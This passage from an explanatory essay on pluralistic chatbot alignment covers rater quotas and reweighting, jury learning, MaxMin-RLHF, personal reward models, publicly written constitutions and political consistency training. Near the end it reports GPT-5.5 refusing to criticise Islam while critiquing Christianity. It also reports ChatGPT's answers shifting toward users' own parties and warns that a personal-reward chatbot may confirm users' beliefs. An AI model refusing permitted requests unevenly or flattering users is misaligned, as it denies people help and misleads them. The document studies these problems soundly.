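A chatbot's essay on immigration can involve all three roles. The company can choose the tone, economists can check claims about wages, and the public has the best claim to decide whether the chatbot should take a side. Coyne recommends collecting separate ratings for separate qualities. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how much each quality counts. Coyne also warns of companies that present their raters as independent while keeping control, which makes the raters seem responsible for harm.

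Some remedies change only how developers use the ratings, such as building reward models that give each answer a range of scores, or training on every rating instead of only the majority's. The others change whose judgements count, or how much weight each person's judgements get.

### Quotas and weights

Imagine a pool of 100 raters in which only ten belong to a group that makes up 40% of the public. To meet a quota, a developer could keep those ten and 15 of the others, for a balanced panel of 25. Alternatively, the developer could keep all 100, counting each of the ten four times and each of the others two-thirds of a time. A standard formula gives the size of the balanced pool that would be equally precise:

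(sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights) = 100²/200 = 50

Reweighting therefore wastes less data than the quota. But in both cases ten people supply 40% of the signal, and neither method can recover opinions that none of those ten hold.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested both methods on the PRISM chatbot ratings. They used a procedure for picking members of citizens' assemblies by lot. It sets up a lottery over all the panels that meet the quotas, and makes the chance of selection as high as possible for the person least likely to be picked. The quotas matched American adults on seven attributes, including age, religion and education. The largest panel that met them had 145 of the 1,394 raters and kept 5,737 of the 57,750 preference pairs. For the reweighted version, the researchers kept every pair and weighted each rater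 by their chance of selection.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B on each version with DPO, then asked the models 3,000 questions based on 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans helped write. GPT-5.2 ranked the answers. The panel's model beat the full pool's model 61.8% of the time, while the reweighted model beat the full pool's model only 52.0% of the time.

Better representation alone does not easily explain the difference between these results. Sana and colleagues prove that the reweighted objective equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery could draw, so both methods should help about equally on average. The panel drawn may have been better than average by chance, or repetition may have helped. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so each of the panel's pairs came up about 20 times and each of the full pool's pairs about twice. A model trained on PRISM's own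 representative American sample, with each pair used about 12 times, ranked second.

When Sana and colleagues shortened training on the two small datasets so that all the models changed by similar amounts, the ranking stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly. Training on 145 randomly chosen raters would be a more direct check. Even the small gain from reweighting has two possible causes, because that version also stopped prolific raters from having more influence than others.

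Quotas balance only the attributes they cover. Just 56 of the 145 panel members were based in the United States, because the quotas did not cover country. They did not cover politics either, so the panel could match the census and still lean to one side on immigration. The researchers acknowledge that quotas are imperfect proxies for values. A quota for politics would probably shrink the panel further, and raters would have to disclose more private information.

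### Giving raters a real choice

Even a perfectly representative pool of raters can choose only among answers that models have written. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations, and chose among four answers to each. For most prompts, the answers differed along the two axes that Tao and colleagues used to map countries' values.

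People's choices spread widely across the map, but when 21 leading models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their scores fell in the corner for secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people's scores fell in the region the models covered.

This comparison exaggerates how much more people vary than models do. Each person's position is based on about 14 prompts and each model's on about 42, so chance spreads people's positions more widely. But chance cannot explain why all the models ended up in the same corner.

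Raters can teach models less because the models' answers are similar. If a model argues for a particular view on immigration in 5% of its answers, a set of four independent answers will include that view 19% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that sets of four included a traditional answer 15% of the time. When they asked a model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

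They then used both kinds of set for preference training, in which a judge model always picked the answer closer to a given value. Models fine-tuned on ordinary sets beat their original versions only about half the time, while those fine-tuned on the varied sets won about 70–90% of the time. Varied answers from one model worked better than ordinary answers from 21 models. The experiment shows that variety makes a value easier to learn, but it doesn't show whether people would prefer the trained models, because the same judge picked the training answers and scored the results.

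Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can study disagreement directly. The raters earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education, which makes a dataset of this size expensive. Another limitation is that a model's output determines which values count as diverse.

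### Juries of predicted raters

In ordinary training, the make-up of the rater pool determines whose view wins. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) made this an explicit choice in *Jury Learning*. They trained a model to predict how each of thousands of raters would score a comment's toxicity. A moderator then chooses the make-up of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men. The program draws 100 juries with that make-up, averages the predicted scores within each, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict.

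The program can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. Suppose a comment counts as toxic if it scores 1 or higher, and six jurors average 1.4 while the other six average 0.4. The jury's score is 0.9, so the comment stays up. Replacing two lenient jurors with strict ones raises the score to 1.07, and the comment comes down.

On a scale from 0 to 4, a standard classifier's predictions were off by an average of 1.12 points for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. The jury model reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62. Across all raters, its error was 0.61, compared with 0.81 for a version that was given raters' groups but not their individual identities, so much of the improvement came from learning how each person rates.

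Gordon and colleagues also asked online moderators to design juries. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White raters found among the original raters, and their verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on about 14% of comments. The researchers did not compare these juries with one that matched the original raters, so some of those differences may come from the new prediction method rather than from the juries' makeup.

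One objection is that juries treat each group as if all its members agreed. Gordon and colleagues reply that the model predicts individuals and shows moderators how much a group's members differ. This reply works only if the predictions are accurate. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, tested jury learning and several other methods on five datasets. Jury learning often came second to their own method but did much worse on the largest dataset, where only 40% of the test raters also appeared in the training data, compared with at least 85% in the others. The model has no personal history for a new rater, which may explain the poor result.

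Another difficulty is that some groups have few raters. The largest dataset had 17,172 raters but 2,535 combinations of demographic traits, or about seven people per combination. Gordon and colleagues' program does not fill seats from a group with too few raters. Xu and colleagues instead filled gaps with ratings from a language model playing members of the group. These matched people's ratings moderately well. But Occhipinti and colleagues found that giving a model the profile of a group member to play often makes it exaggerate the group's views, so the added ratings could reflect stereotypes of the group rather than what its members think.

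Gordon and colleagues accept that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. They argue that organisations should publish the make-up of their juries so that other people can object, which they can't do when an ordinary majority vote hides who decided. Whether to exclude prejudiced raters depends on their role. Prejudice is a reason to doubt raters who are supplying evidence about whether a comment harms its target. But if raters have authority because they are a sample of the public, excluding people for their opinions weakens that authority, and it may be better to limit what any jury can decide.

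### Serving the worst-off group

A developer can also let the ratings themselves define the groups, which avoids sorting people by race or religion. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, do this as follows:

1. Start with several reward models.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on its own raters, and repeat until the groups settle.
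4. At each step of reinforcement learning, find the group with the lowest average reward and train the language model on that group's scores.

In the earlier two-group example, group 1 chooses answer A to the immigration question 80% of the time and group 2 chooses it 30% of the time. If each group's scores for A and B average zero, the worst-off group does best when the model gives the two answers equally often, however many raters each group has. With standard training at β = 0.1, the model gives A 99.8% of the time when group 1 makes 70% of the comparisons.

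The result depends on where each group's scale starts, which cannot be determined from comparisons. Adding 1 to both of group 2's scores makes that group look better off, and with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy would then give A 95% of the time. Developers therefore have to decide when two groups count as equally well off.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method using GPT-4 to simulate raters in three pairs of groups with different preferences. The table shows how often the trained models beat the starting model, judged by the second group's standards. The last column covers pools in which the first group outnumbered the second ten to one.

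| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF (%) | One reward model, equal groups (%) | One reward model, 10:1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| 2 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| 3 | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

The first group's results stayed between 53% and 58%, so helping the second group did not noticeably hurt the first. But MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned from equal groups too, so the middle column is the fairer comparison, and the gains there are only 2 to 8 points. With 50 test questions per comparison, chance could explain most of these gains.

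The method also gives a small, extreme group as much protection as any other. If prejudiced raters form their own cluster and are the least satisfied, training will move the model towards their preferences. Developers could exclude that cluster, but they would then be choosing whose views count, which the automatic grouping was meant to avoid. Developers also choose the number of clusters, and if they choose too few, a small group is merged into a larger one.

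### A reward model for each person

One extension of this idea is to give every rater a personal reward model. Most people rate too few answers to train one from scratch, so *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds these models from a few shared components. Each rater's model scores an answer by taking a weighted average of the components' scores, with weights specific to that rater. Training fits the components and the weights together.

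For example, one component might score A at 2 and B at 0, while another scores A at 0 and B at 1. A rater with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 then scores A at 1.4 and B at 0.3, so the predicted chance of choosing A is 75%. For a rater with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, it is 40%. But the method models a person poorly if their views are not a mixture of the shared components, which is most likely for people with unusual opinions.

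*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* treats the personal models as potential jury members. A company could instead give each user a chatbot trained on that user's own reward model, without merging users' preferences. The main objection is that such a chatbot may only confirm what its user already believes. The Princeton audit of ChatGPT found that its answers shifted slightly towards users' own parties when memory was on, and training directly on a user's approval could produce a larger shift. Some people's ratings also change too much to be a good guide to what they want.

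A partial answer is to limit what the personal model controls. Users have a strong claim to choose a chatbot's tone and the length of its answers, but their approval of an answer is poor evidence that it gives the right dose of a medicine. It is harder to decide how much control they should have over political answers. A user may reasonably ask for the best case for view B on immigration, but a chatbot that always leaves out the case for view A would mislead them.

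### Letting the public write the principles

When a model does the rating, the public can help to write the principles it applies. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 American adults how a chatbot should behave. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicate, hateful and irrelevant statements, among others, which left 275. A program then sorted the voters into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other, and scored each statement:

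consensus = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

Statements needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the final list, or "constitution". If 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller group agree with a statement, its score is 0.67 and it fails. If 86% of both groups agree, its score is 0.74 and it passes, although overall support is about the same.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses this by letting the smaller opinion group block a statement, but a minority spread across both groups still cannot. If 10% of each group strongly opposes a statement and everyone else agrees, it passes with a score of 0.81.

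Requiring consensus also tends to leave out the most divisive questions. If the two groups disagreed about how a chatbot should discuss immigration, no principle on the subject would pass, and the chatbot's answers would depend on its earlier training and the judge's reading of other principles.

Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a stereotyping test and did equally well in language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing. But the researchers had no direct measure of how closely it followed the principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet tested whether such models follow each principle. The researchers also screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, and could not balance the sample by race with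 the survey company's tools.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its existing Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI made some changes where they did not. The company decided which changes to adopt, so the participants provided evidence about public opinion but had no authority over the result.

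### Treating both sides alike

Developers can also train for consistency, which does not require raters to say which political view is right. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used matched requests about subjects on opposite sides of American politics. GPT-5.5 wrote a long, detailed critique of Christianity when asked, but when asked to criticise Islam, it refused to write a "blanket attack" and distinguished the religion from extremists.

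For training, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic. Gemini then scored new answers on a scale between the two, and the reward was highest at the midpoint. They multiplied this reward by a score for helpfulness, so that the model could not earn a high reward by hedging or refusing. On other prompts, the reward was based only on helpfulness.

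About 1,000 prompts were enough to change Qwen3-14B substantially. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, its score for balanced tone and framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, compared with 47.4% for the best of the leading models tested. Its "helpfulness consistency" rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. Despite its name, this measure is the average helpfulness of all the answers, so a model that helped only one side could score the same as one that half-helped both. On Anthropic's even-handedness test, which does compare the two sides, the model rose from 82% to 98%.

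The method saves the cost of human raters, but what counts as balanced then depends on Gemini's examples. If its left-leaning examples are mild and its right-leaning ones extreme, the midpoint will lie to the right of centre. Phan and colleagues checked the examples for such asymmetry, but they have not tested examples written by people, and their topics are mostly American.

A midpoint may differ from what the public wants or what the evidence supports. Phan and colleagues say their training leaves consensus positions unchanged, and suggest that developers could instead aim for the policies a citizens' assembly would recommend. The method they cite uses language models to play the assembly's members, so it would still depend on how accurately models can stand in for people.
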